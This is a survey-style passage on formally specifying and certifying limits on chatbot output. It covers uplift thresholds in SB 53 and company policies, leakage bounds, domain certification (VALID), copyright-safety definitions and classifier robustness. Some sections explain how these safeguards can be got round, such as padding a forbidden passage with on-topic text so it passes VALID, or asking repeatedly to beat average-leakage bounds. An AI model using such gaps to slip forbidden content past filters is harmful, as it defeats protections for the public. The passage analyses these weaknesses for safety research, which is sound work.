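The specification should require the Rust version to produce the same output as the C program only where the C program's behaviour is defined. Researchers call this relation refinement. Suppose a C function computes the average of two numbers as `(a + b) / 2`, using signed 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If both numbers are two billion, their sum is too large, and the C standard doesn't define what happens next. The Rust version may then stop with an error message.

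Most translators don't prove even this. According to *Heimdall* (2026), all but one of the earlier language-model systems it reviews rely on tests or random inputs, so they can miss differences that no test triggers. *Heimdall* instead requires a formal proof of equivalence, but it handles only a special kind of small program that runs inside the Linux kernel. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes tests of correctness, along with measures of safety, speed and whether the translated code reads like normal Rust.

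Using the old program as the specification also preserves its mistakes. If a C program for a hospital pump multiplies a dose by 10 where it should divide, a perfect translation does the same, and the patient would get the wrong dose even though the proof that the two programs match is correct.

### Why "malicious" is not in the code

An encryption routine scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Its postcondition is easy to write: decrypting the result with the key returns the original file. A backup tool uses such a routine to protect its owner's data from thieves. An extortionist can run the same routine on someone else's files and demand money for the key. The code and its proof are identical in both cases. The difference is whether the owner of the files agreed, and neither the file nor the key contains that information.

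A program that copies itself isn't necessarily malicious either. Cohen described a virus that would compress other programs to save disk space, with the user's permission.

A complete program may offer more evidence of its purpose than a single routine. If the program displays a demand for payment, a reader can guess its purpose. But the demand is prose, so interpreting it again raises the problems of paraphrase and implicature.

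A specification can include authorisation by requiring the program to encrypt a file only if it finds an approval with the owner's digital signature. A prover can then try to establish that the program never skips this check. As with signed DNA sequences, such a proof would not rule out that the owner signed under a false impression or that a thief stole the signing key.

A company can enforce such a rule on its own computers, where it controls the accounts and keys. A chatbot that writes an encryption routine usually can't verify who owns the files, and anyone can copy the code and run it elsewhere. The chatbot's developer can require proofs of narrower properties, for example that the code writes only to a folder the user has named. A filter for malicious code has to estimate the user's purpose from the conversation, so it may allow a program for one person and block the same program for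 another.

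## Defining forbidden content as uplift over public knowledge

A chatbot that refuses to write an encryption routine for an extortionist does little to protect anyone, because many free software libraries include one. Cases like this suggest forbidding text based on its uplift instead of its content. Uplift is the ability or knowledge a person gains from a text compared with what they would have had without it, so a specification based on uplift needs a baseline as well as a text. Containment as entailment already needed something similar, since its background theory had to include what readers know and leave out the forbidden content.

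### California's exception for public information

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon.

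The definition excludes risks from information a model provides if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are broadly trained, general-purpose AI models, so another chatbot doesn't count as a public source.

The exclusion limits which risks developers must assess and report, and doesn't itself permit or ban any text. But someone could turn it into a rule for a filter:

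> A text violates the rule if it gives expert-level assistance with a weapon and no public source has the same information in a substantially similar form.

The rule still has to mention weapons, because most information that isn't publicly accessible in a similar form, such as a new poem, is harmless. A checker therefore still has to work out what the text conveys, and the uplift condition adds a second semantic question, which is whether any public source conveys the same thing.

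A sound check could treat information as public only if it finds a matching source. It would block some public information whose source it missed, such as an old thesis in Finnish, but this error is on the safe side. Matching is riskier because the check could accept a source that lacks a crucial detail. If a public account of a procedure omits one temperature that the chatbot includes, the two may look almost identical, although only the chatbot's version works.

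It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to single facts or to a whole answer. Suppose 30 articles each describe one step of a procedure, and a chatbot puts the steps in order. Every step is publicly accessible, but the ordered procedure may not be. The word "form" suggests that arrangement matters, but the law's definitions don't explain the phrase. An analysis from the California State Assembly repeats the law's wording, while another from the California Legislature describes the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form as a publicly available source". "The same" is a stricter test than "similar", so the ordered procedure might be excluded under the law's wording but not under the second analysis's version.

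The set *P* of permitted strings also depends on the date. If a chemist posts a dangerous procedure on a website tomorrow, a chatbot's version of it stops being a violation. If the chemist copied the procedure from a chatbot, it is debatable whether the website counts as a source other than a foundation model.

### Baselines of 2021 and 2023

AI companies use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, has three tiers.

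| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" |
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Unspecified, or experts | "publicly available information or search engines" |
| OpenAI, Tier 2, known threats | Novices | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" |
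| OpenAI, Tier 3, novel threats | Experts | None stated |

A model meets Anthropic's first threshold if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The policy doesn't specify what the help is compared with. A model meets the second threshold if a team could use it to do work that would "otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". A footnote to "otherwise" gives the year 2023 as an example. OpenAI's Tier 1 covers models that offer "minimal advantage" over public information or minor uplift to experts. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

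Fixing the baseline year keeps the standard from gradually loosening. Suppose a company compared each model only with the one before, and each new model multiplied a novice's chance of success by 1.1. No single model would add much, but ten in a row would multiply the chance by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

The disadvantage is that a fixed baseline gradually stops measuring what a refusal achieves. If other companies' chatbots already give certain help freely, refusing to give it prevents little, even if the help goes far beyond what anyone could get in 2021. It will also become harder to know what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, because fewer novices will have worked without AI.

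The baseline year also matters, because OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT while Anthropic's includes GPT-4. Help that GPT-4 could already give counts as uplift on OpenAI's baseline but not on Anthropic's. The companies don't contradict each other, since their baselines apply to different kinds of weapon, but anyone writing a single specification would have to choose. SB 53 provides a third option, a baseline that has no fixed year, changes with the public record and excludes foundation models. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning and leaves SB 53's definition to separate documents.

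These thresholds all classify models rather than texts. Anthropic, for example, treats Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known weapons but not with novel ones. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the Tier 2 wording as the "High" threshold in an older company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model at that level until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. The measures Anthropic lists for models above its first threshold include classifiers, which apply rules about content. Uplift therefore determines whether a model needs a filter, but the filter still has to identify text about weapons.

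### From 0.1 to 0.9

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a formula for what a conversation adds. Take a question whose correct answer is forbidden. Let *p* be the probability that a reader assigns to that answer before the conversation, and *p*′ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

> *p*′ log(*p*′/*p*)

Here are some examples in natural logarithms:

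| Before (*p*) | After (*p*′) | Ratio (*p*′/*p*) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 200 | 1.06 |

In the first two rows the reader's belief grows by the same factor, so the logarithm of the ratio is 2.20 in both. But a reader whose final belief is 0.009 still almost certainly lacks the answer. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the final belief, which makes the leakage in the first row 100 times that in the second. In the third row, the reader had already found the answer in a library and learns nothing from the chatbot, however explicit its text is. The leakage is therefore zero, as it should be under a definition based on uplift.

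Other comparisons are harder to justify. The formula gives a higher leakage for the reader who ends at 0.2 than for the reader who goes from 0.5 to certainty, even though the second reader now has the answer. A small leakage can also matter when many people read the same text. If a million readers each guess in proportion to their beliefs, moving them all from 0.001 to 0.009 produces about 8,000 more correct guesses. Whether that is worse than fully informing one person depends on what people can do with the answer.

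If several answers are forbidden, the leakage is the sum over all of them, and permissible answers don't count. For example, a chatbot that convinces a would-be poisoner that flour is deadly has leaked no forbidden information. Mutual information, by contrast, would include his confidence about flour.

### Several exchanges and the cost to honest users

A filter may behave randomly, so a guarantee has to concern expected leakage, the average over the replies it might return. Glukhov and colleagues require this average to be at most some number ε in a single exchange, for every reader in a specified collection and every question the reader might ask. They then prove that the expected leakage over *k* separate exchanges is at most

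> *k*ε + *D*

*D* measures how much the replies depend on each other given the forbidden answer. If they are independent given that answer, *D* is zero, and with ε = 0.1, ten exchanges leak at most 1.0.

A game with two coins shows why *D* is necessary. A prize is in the left box if both coins landed the same way up, and in the right box otherwise. Someone who learns how one coin landed still gives each box a probability of 0.5, but learning how both landed raises their belief in the correct box to 1. Each report alone leaks nothing, but the two together leak 0.69, all of which comes from *D*.

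Even without *D*, the bound gets weaker with every exchange. A reader who starts at 0.1 can gain at most log 10, or about 2.30, by becoming certain. With ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds this from the 24th exchange and no longer guarantees anything. The count also has to include questions the reader asks through other accounts or friends, which a developer may be unable to track.

Glukhov and colleagues show that a filter can satisfy such a bound with randomised response, a technique from surveys. The filter returns the model's reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. They set *t* to ε divided by the largest expected leakage that an unfiltered exchange could cause. If that leakage is 2.0 and ε is 0.1, then *t* is 0.05.

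If an empty reply is worthless to honest users, the filter multiplies the expected value of their exchanges by *t*. In the example, they lose 95% of the value wherever the filter applies.

Malicious users still do better than the bound might suggest, because the bound applies to an average. The filter meets it even though one in 20 malicious users gets the complete dangerous answer on the first attempt, and someone who asks 20 times in separate conversations has a 64% chance of getting it at least once.

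Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) criticise averages for this reason in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* and measure the leakage of each disclosed outcome separately. Their measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the outcome raises the probability of any value of the secret. The strictest form of limit on this measure must hold for every possible outcome, so a filter that occasionally releases the full answer would fail. But for a secret with two possible values, the measure is log 9 both for a move from 0.1 to 0.9 and for a move from 0.001 to 0.009, and Glukhov and colleagues wanted to avoid scoring such moves equally.

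A better filter than randomised response could be kinder to honest users, but only up to a point. Glukhov and colleagues prove that for any filter with the guarantee, the information an honest user gains about their own question is at most

> ε + *R* + *W*

*R* is how much uncertainty about the honest question would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one. *W* is how far the reply moves a malicious reader towards permissible answers. The theorem uses the combination of reader and forbidden question that gives the tightest limit.

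For a user who asks about comets, *R* is large because weapons chemistry doesn't answer any question about comets, so the limit has no practical effect. For an inspector who wants to recognise an illegal laboratory, *R* is close to zero because the inspector needs to know much the same steps as the illegal chemist. Accurate replies about those steps don't move anyone towards permissible answers either, so *W* is also small. The filter can therefore let the inspector learn little more than it would let the chemist learn.

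The limit applies to filters that treat everyone who sends the same question alike. A developer can avoid it by verifying who is asking, and Anthropic's policy includes exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users. The specification then classifies a text together with the person asking, as DNA synthesis companies do when they investigate a customer.

### The inputs to the formula

The formula requires a set of forbidden answers. For a multiple-choice question, whoever sets the question can mark one option as correct. For an open question, such as a request for malware, Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the forbidden answers could be "the set of all output strings containing a malware implementation". Someone has to define that set before anyone can calculate the leakage, so the formula needs a solution to the semantic problem as an input.

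Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure called maximal leakage that does not depend on what the adversary wants to know. They argue that a measure should assume as little as possible about the adversary, because a false assumption would void the guarantee. Maximal leakage therefore takes the worst case over everything an adversary could want to work out about a secret. If an observation leaks 3 bits, it makes a correct guess about any of these things at most 2^3 = 8 times as likely.

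A strict limit on what users can learn about a secret works well for a password, because nobody without permission should learn anything about it. For a chatbot, the secret would be something like all of the model's chemistry knowledge, so a strict limit would also stop students from learning chemistry. To exempt them, someone would have to list the dangerous conclusions, and that list is again the set of forbidden answers.

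The definition also has to specify whose probability *p* is. A professional chemist who starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.11, whereas a student who starts at 0.001 could gain up to 6.9. Yet the chemist may be able to complete the answer from a vague hint that means nothing to the student. If the collection of readers includes both, the filter has to block hints that would help the chemist as well as full explanations that would help the student.

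Glukhov and colleagues use a language model as the reader in their evaluation method because anyone who runs the model can obtain the probabilities it assigns to each option. There is no comparable way to obtain a person's probabilities. A designer could also measure how far the chatbot's output diverges from a baseline set by a second language model trained without dangerous material.

Shannon's information theory doesn't measure how much work it takes to deduce a forbidden answer from a text, even once the forbidden answers and the reader have been specified. Suppose a text contains the product of two secret primes. If the product is 8,633, a patient reader can factor it into 89 × 97. If the primes have 300 digits each, nobody knows how to find them on an ordinary computer within a human lifetime. But the product determines the primes in both cases, so by Shannon's measure both texts reveal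 them completely.

By the same reasoning, a chemistry textbook "contains" every consequence of what it states. An ideal reader of the textbook already knows all these consequences, and so gains nothing when a chatbot spells out one that a real student would have taken years to find. If public knowledge includes all the consequences of all public books, a definition based on uplift forbids hardly anything.

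Cryptographers faced this difficulty decades ago. Issa and colleagues describe semantic security, a definition by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali that limits the adversary's computing time. An encryption scheme meets this definition if seeing an encrypted message gives the adversary only a negligible advantage in guessing any easily computed fact about the original. The encrypted message may determine the original completely, as long as nobody can recover it in a feasible time.

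### A reader with limited computing power

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, apply a similar limit to information itself. They start from a family *V* of prediction rules, which represents everything a reader is able to compute. Each rule takes a text *X* and assigns probabilities to the possible answers *Y*. The usable information is

> I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y* | ∅) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

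The first term is the reader's average error without the text, and the second is the average error with it. The error is −log of the probability that a rule assigns to the true answer, and each term uses the rule in *V* with the lowest average error.

For the two coins, let *X* be a text that reports how both landed, and *Y* the box with the prize.

1. Without the text, the best rule gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the error is log 2, or 0.69.
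2. Suppose *V* contains only rules that take account of one coin. The best rule still gives each box 1/2, so the error stays at 0.69 and the usable information is zero.
3. Suppose *V* also contains rules that compare the coins. The best of these gives the correct box a probability of 1, so the error falls to zero and the usable information is 0.69.

If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

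Suppose a chatbot adds the sentence "The prize is in the left box" to a text that reports two matching coins, and adds the corresponding sentence to every other report. The Shannon information doesn't change, because the coins already determined the answer. But for the reader who can use only one coin, the usable information rises from zero to 0.69. Computation can therefore create usable information, although the data processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information. Usable information fits the worry about chatbots much better, since a model that works out a dangerous consequence from public textbooks does add something for most readers.

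The repair depends on the choice of *V*. For a human reader, *V* would have to describe what a student could work out in a month with a library, a calculator and perhaps another chatbot, and nobody can specify that formally. A designer could instead let *V* be the rules that language models of a certain size can learn, and estimate the usable information by training such models on texts paired with answers. A theorem would then hold for those models, but it might not hold for a human who is better at chemistry than they are, or who asks a stronger model for help.

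Usable information corrects how the measure treats deduction, but someone still has to specify the forbidden answers *Y* that readers must not deduce. It is also an average over many texts.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All these formulas concern what readers believe. A person may know every step of a procedure and still fail to carry it out in the lab, so researchers have also tried to measure uplift in ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

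From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received only safety training and a lesson in using language models. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The first group's resources were therefore close to the baseline in SB 53, which is public sources other than foundation models.

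The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with access to language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about 2.6.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. For growing cells, the success rate was 68.8% with language models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42. The interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

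Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, though newer models may not. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent within eight weeks, but it doesn't show how much later models help.

Such a trial also couldn't easily classify a single text. Participants with language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the whole trial, and the trial measured the combined effect of all the replies. To test one text, researchers would have to give it to one group and withhold it from another. If 6.6% of people succeed without the text, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If the text raised the rate by only one percentage point, they would need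 about 10,000 in each group. Every new text would require new participants, because people can't forget what an earlier text taught them.

Texts can also provide uplift only in combination. In the game with two coins, a trial of either report alone would show no uplift, so a filter that relied on such trials would pass both. Researchers also couldn't ethically give novices a suspected synthesis route for a real weapon to see whether it works. Hong and colleagues used a stand-in task, so applying their result to weapons requires judging how similar that task is to making one.

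A trial is better suited to comparing whole systems. Researchers could give one group a chatbot with a filter, another the same chatbot without it, and a third only the internet. If the trial was large enough and the filtered group did no better than the internet group, this would be evidence that the filter's rules about content prevent most of the uplift. A trial like this could help validate a specification, but only after someone had written it.

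## Certificates that a chatbot stays on topic

A developer who can't define harmful text can often say what a chatbot is for. A health service's chatbot should talk about health, so it has no reason to explain tax fraud, however a user words the request. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove a limit on how likely a chatbot is to produce a given off-topic text.

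They divide all possible texts into three groups. The target domain contains what the chatbot should write. The forbidden set F contains the off-topic texts worth preventing, and the third group contains harmless off-topic texts, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times. To decide whether a text belongs in F, they suggest asking whether anyone would try to extract it and whether it could hurt someone. Instructions for tax fraud meet both criteria. A developer might also include love poems, because people who use a health chatbot to write poems for free increase its owner's costs.

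The judgements so far are informal. Formally, the system has a certificate ε for a text *y* if, for every prompt *x*, the probability that it answers with exactly *y* is at most ε. A domain certificate requires this for every *y* in F. "Every prompt" includes attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot cover.

### A guide that never sees the prompt

The VALID algorithm combines a capable general model L with a small guide model G, which developers train only on text from the target domain.

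1. L reads the prompt *x* and proposes a text *y* that is N tokens long.
2. G computes the probability G(*y*) that it would have written the same text. It doesn't see the prompt.
3. The system releases *y* if log₂(L(*y* | *x*) / G(*y*)) is at most *k*N, where the developer chooses *k*.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

With *k* = 2, a text passes if its tokens are, on average, at most 2² = 4 times as probable under L as under G. Emde and colleagues give an example where L assigns each token a probability of 0.1. If G assigns 0.05 to each token of an on-topic text, the ratio is 2 per token and the text passes. If G assigns 0.01 to each token of an off-topic text, the ratio is 10 and the text fails.

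If M is the whole system, the certificate is

> M(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*k*N) · T · G(*y*)

The proof starts with a single attempt, in which the system can release *y* only if L proposes it and it passes the test. If *y* fails the test, the probability of release is zero. If it passes, the probability that L proposes it, L(*y* | *x*), is at most 2^(*k*N) · G(*y*). Summing over at most T attempts gives the factor T. The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side because G doesn't take it as input, so the bound holds for any prompt.

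A prompt that makes L almost certain to write a forbidden text also makes the ratio large, so the system rejects the text. An attacker who wants a particular text released therefore has to keep L's probability of writing it low.

One could also use the guide alone, but small specialised models perform poorly. On a toy task of sorting characters, a model trained like the guide completed 60% to 67% of sequences correctly, compared with 91% to 93% for a general model.

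### Shakespeare, computing news and medicine

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three domains.

| Target domain | General model | Guide's parameters | Off-topic test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million | Film reviews, an old Bible and other texts |
| News about computing | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109 million | The same, plus news on other subjects |
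| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million | Questions on other subjects, such as geography |

With *k* set so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts in each of the three domains had a bound below 10^-10.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because any particular long text is improbable. If L gave each token a probability of 0.1, it would write a given 128-token text with probability 10^-128. Comparing the bound with L's own probabilities is more informative. For 99% of the off-topic answers in the medical test, the bound was at least 10^6 times lower than the probability L assigned to the answer after an ordinary prompt. The median factor was about 10^24.

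A domain certificate depends on the worst text in the sample. The researchers could lower every bound in the medical test to 10^-5 by rejecting about 15% of on-topic answers. On PubMedQA, a test on medical research, the score fell from 73.4% with no restriction to 66.7% with a certificate of 10^-5 and 47.7% with 10^-10. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the rejections of on-topic answers for most values of *k* and made the bound only five times as large.

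Emde and colleagues imagine a chatbot that answers ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year. They suggest a certificate of about 10^-9 for an owner who can tolerate one answer from the forbidden sample per year. But the certificate limits each text separately. Any one text can be expected to appear at most 0.3 times a year, and the limits for a sample of 10,000 texts add up to more than 3,000 appearances a year.

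### From one text to one meaning

This matters much more for F as a whole. For a text with N = 20, *k* = 2, T = 1 and a guide probability of 0.01 for each token, G(*y*) is 10^-40 and 2^(*k*N) is about 1.1 × 10^12, so the bound is about 1.1 × 10^-28.

A user who wants to commit tax fraud doesn't need that exact text. If 10^30 such texts share its meaning, their bounds add up to about 110. A probability can't exceed 1, so the certificates then put no limit on the chance that the chatbot conveys that meaning.

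Whether 10^30 is realistic depends on how freely a writer can vary the text. Each token multiplies the bound by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the sum passes 1 once there are more than 25 usable choices per token on average. A writer rewording a single sentence probably has fewer choices than that, but F includes every text that would help with tax fraud, and users seldom need one particular sentence.

A better guide might not solve this. In the example, the guide's probabilities for all 10^30 texts add up to only 10^-10, so writing freely, it would produce one of them about once in ten billion attempts, but the factor 2^(*k*N) still makes the sum useless. Emde and colleagues have a good reason to let the threshold grow with length. With their per-token probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio grows by 1 per token for on-topic text and by 3.3 for off-topic text, so a fixed threshold of 40 would reject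 every on-topic answer longer than 40 tokens and pass off-topic answers of up to 12.

A threshold that grows with length also allows a forbidden passage to pass if it is padded with enough ordinary text. With the same probabilities and *k* = 2, a forbidden passage of 20 tokens fails the test by itself. If L surrounds it with 27 tokens of ordinary medical text and the per-token probabilities stay the same, the average ratio falls below 4 and the whole answer passes. The certificate still holds, because any one padded text is extremely improbable. Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which the prompt tells L to begin with a string that G scores highly. They reply that attackers can't see G's scores and that G was not trained on text about bombs.

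A chatbot may rarely go off topic even when the bound on it is useless. At the setting that best separated the medical test texts, VALID would have rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the on-topic ones. But these rates are measurements, like any other classifier's error rates.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that F can't be enumerated and is hard to describe precisely, and they certify a finite sample instead. Even the sample required judgement. They removed answers that weren't clearly off-topic, such as "10 million people every year", which could be about a city or a disease. For computing news, they replaced the highest probabilities with the 99.99th percentile, because the highest belonged to meaningless repetitions.

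Another problem is that G scores a response without the prompt. For a tax chatbot, "Once a year" gets the same score whether the question was about tax reports or showers, though it is a good answer only to the first. G may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. "Do not take aspirin with warfarin" and "You can take aspirin with warfarin" are both medical, so a certificate for a medical chatbot doesn't protect against the second. Emde and colleagues accept that their method can keep a model from discussing other subjects but probably can't align it.

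### A model that never read the book

VALID adapts an earlier idea from copyright. To establish infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn the access requirement into mathematics. For each copyrighted work C, they take a "safe" model that never saw C in training. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x*, every work C and every output *y*,

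> *p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* · safe_C(*y* | *x*)

Here *k* applies to the whole text instead of each token, so the inequality also holds for any set of texts, with the same factor. Suppose the safe model has a 2^-100 chance of writing something substantially similar to a certain poem. If *k* is 10, the real model's chance is at most 2^-90. Proving this doesn't require listing the similar texts or defining "substantially similar", but nobody can calculate the 2^-100 without a definition. Vyas and colleagues argue that the safe model's chance should be tiny for a long work, since a model that never saw the work could reproduce it only by accident.

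One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every text the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This works well when the two models mostly agree.

Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that it can also fail completely. Suppose a user describes the ideas in a book without quoting it. One model has memorised the book under that description and returns it with probability 1, while the other has never seen the book and gives it a probability of 2^-100. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2^-100 for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model returns the book with certainty. The inequality still holds, but only with *k* = 100 for this prompt. Cohen's proof uses a training method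 designed to memorise in this way, so it shows that the definition allows this failure, but not that ordinary models fail this way.

Keeping *k* small for all prompts isn't enough either. As with limits on leakage per exchange, the guarantee weakens as prompts accumulate. For any *k* above zero, Cohen constructs models that satisfy the guarantee but still let a user reconstruct the entire training set by sending enough prompts.

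Cohen also collects objections from other researchers. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann consider the definition legally wrong, because someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Researchers in several papers doubt that anyone can remove all the duplicates from a large training set. For example, if a review in the second half quotes a poem from the first, the second model isn't safe for that poem. Still, Cohen thinks the method may give useful protection in many natural settings.

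Cohen's replacement definition protects careful users. It requires that if someone would be very unlikely to copy a work using a model that had no access to it, they are also unlikely to copy it using the real model. The proofs treat "substantially similar" and "ideas" as functions given by the law, which nobody computes.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) extends near access-freeness by limiting how far a risky model may diverge from a safe one at every step of writing. It assumes that the infringing material is known and absent from the safe model's training data.

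Copying is easier to rule out than dangerous content, because copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas but not the ideas themselves. A cook, for example, may explain a published recipe in new words. But instructions for synthesizing a weapon are dangerous however they are worded, and a model that never saw one account of them may have learned the same steps from another.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that compares several models' probabilities instead of relying on one safe model. In each round, the system draws a text from one of *n* models at random. The chance that it releases the text is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all *n* probabilities. Suppose *s* is 2 and three models assign a text probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.3. The two lowest average 0, so the system never releases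 the text. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of release is 0.15/0.2 = 75%.

So in one round, the chance of releasing a text from any given set is at most the average chance for any *s* of the models. Over ten rounds, it is at most ten times that. If the two safest models would give harmful advice once in a million answers on average, the system does so at most once in 100,000. The bound covers the whole set of harmful texts, and the algorithm works without a definition of "harmful". But someone still needs a definition to find out whether the models are safe. And if the models all learned the same mistake about a drug, they will agree on it. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the analysis assumes more safe models than unsafe ones.

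### Synonyms, boxes and the embedding gap

A developer could also try to prove that a classifier treats paraphrases alike. Research on certified robustness started with small changes to images and later turned to text. The simplest version for text gives each word a list of permitted synonyms. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, the sentence has 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, versions, including the original. Instead of testing each one, a verifier can calculate the range of values that the swaps can produce inside the network. If the classifier's verdict is the same over the whole range, no permitted swap can change it.

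The guarantee is exact for the listed swaps, but it doesn't cover a new word order, a translation or a synonym missing from the list. Another approach uses an embedding, a function that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. If sentences with similar meanings are close together, a proof about every point in a continuous region around one sentence might also cover its paraphrases.

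In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such regions and the meanings they are supposed to represent. A region contains infinitely many points, and usually only a tiny fraction correspond to sentences. Small regions are easier to verify than larger ones, but they contain few or no paraphrases. One of their examples is a chatbot that must recognise when users ask whether it is human, as proposed laws would require. Users can phrase this question in almost unlimited ways.

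A region can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. The researchers asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to a human and asks whether the chatbot is one. Vicuna returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence lies inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

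Casadio and colleagues reduce the gap by drawing a box around the embeddings of a sentence and several of its rewordings, then rotating the box to fit more tightly. These boxes were easier to verify than purely geometric regions and contained more unseen rewordings. But a program has to generate the rewordings, and people have to check whether they keep the meaning, either by reading them or by using similarity scores. Nobody can list the sentences in a box, because the embedding can't be inverted to turn points back into sentences.

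In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply boxes to filters for toxic text. They trained three classifiers and, for 10,000 toxic texts, recorded the numbers each classifier computes just before its verdict. The classifier then takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a score that always increases with the sum, so one corner of a box gives the lowest score. For example, if one number is between 1 and 3 with weight 2, and the only other is between 0 and 4 with weight −1, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

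No classifier passed. The failing points can't be turned back into text, but the researchers found that some of the original toxic texts already scored 0.07 or less. A box drawn around a misclassified text must fail, so ordinary testing would have found this problem too.

They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic texts and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag.

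| Classifier | Toxic test texts caught (of 100) | Share of the fitted distribution flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 | 55 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 80 |

The two columns rank the classifiers differently. The calculation is exact, but the second column describes real toxic text only as well as the fitted distribution does. Both methods define harm by the sample of toxic texts, so the certificates don't cover any kind of harm missing from it.

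### Proofs about what a model will write

Other recent certificates concern the text a language model generates. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) considers attackers who tamper with training data. Developers can train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote on each token. Changing one training example can then corrupt at most one model, which moves at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner leads by 10 votes to 3, three changed examples can't alter the result. But the usual form of this guarantee treats any change of token as harmful, even though many other tokens would continue the sentence with much the same meaning. The paper therefore also considers resistance to specific harmful outputs, which someone has to identify first.

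*BEAVER* (2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer to one prompt satisfies a rule. It explores possible answers token by token, and the bounds get closer as it resolves more of them. Unlike VALID's certificate, the result covers only the prompt tested. A separate program must check whether each complete answer satisfies the rule.

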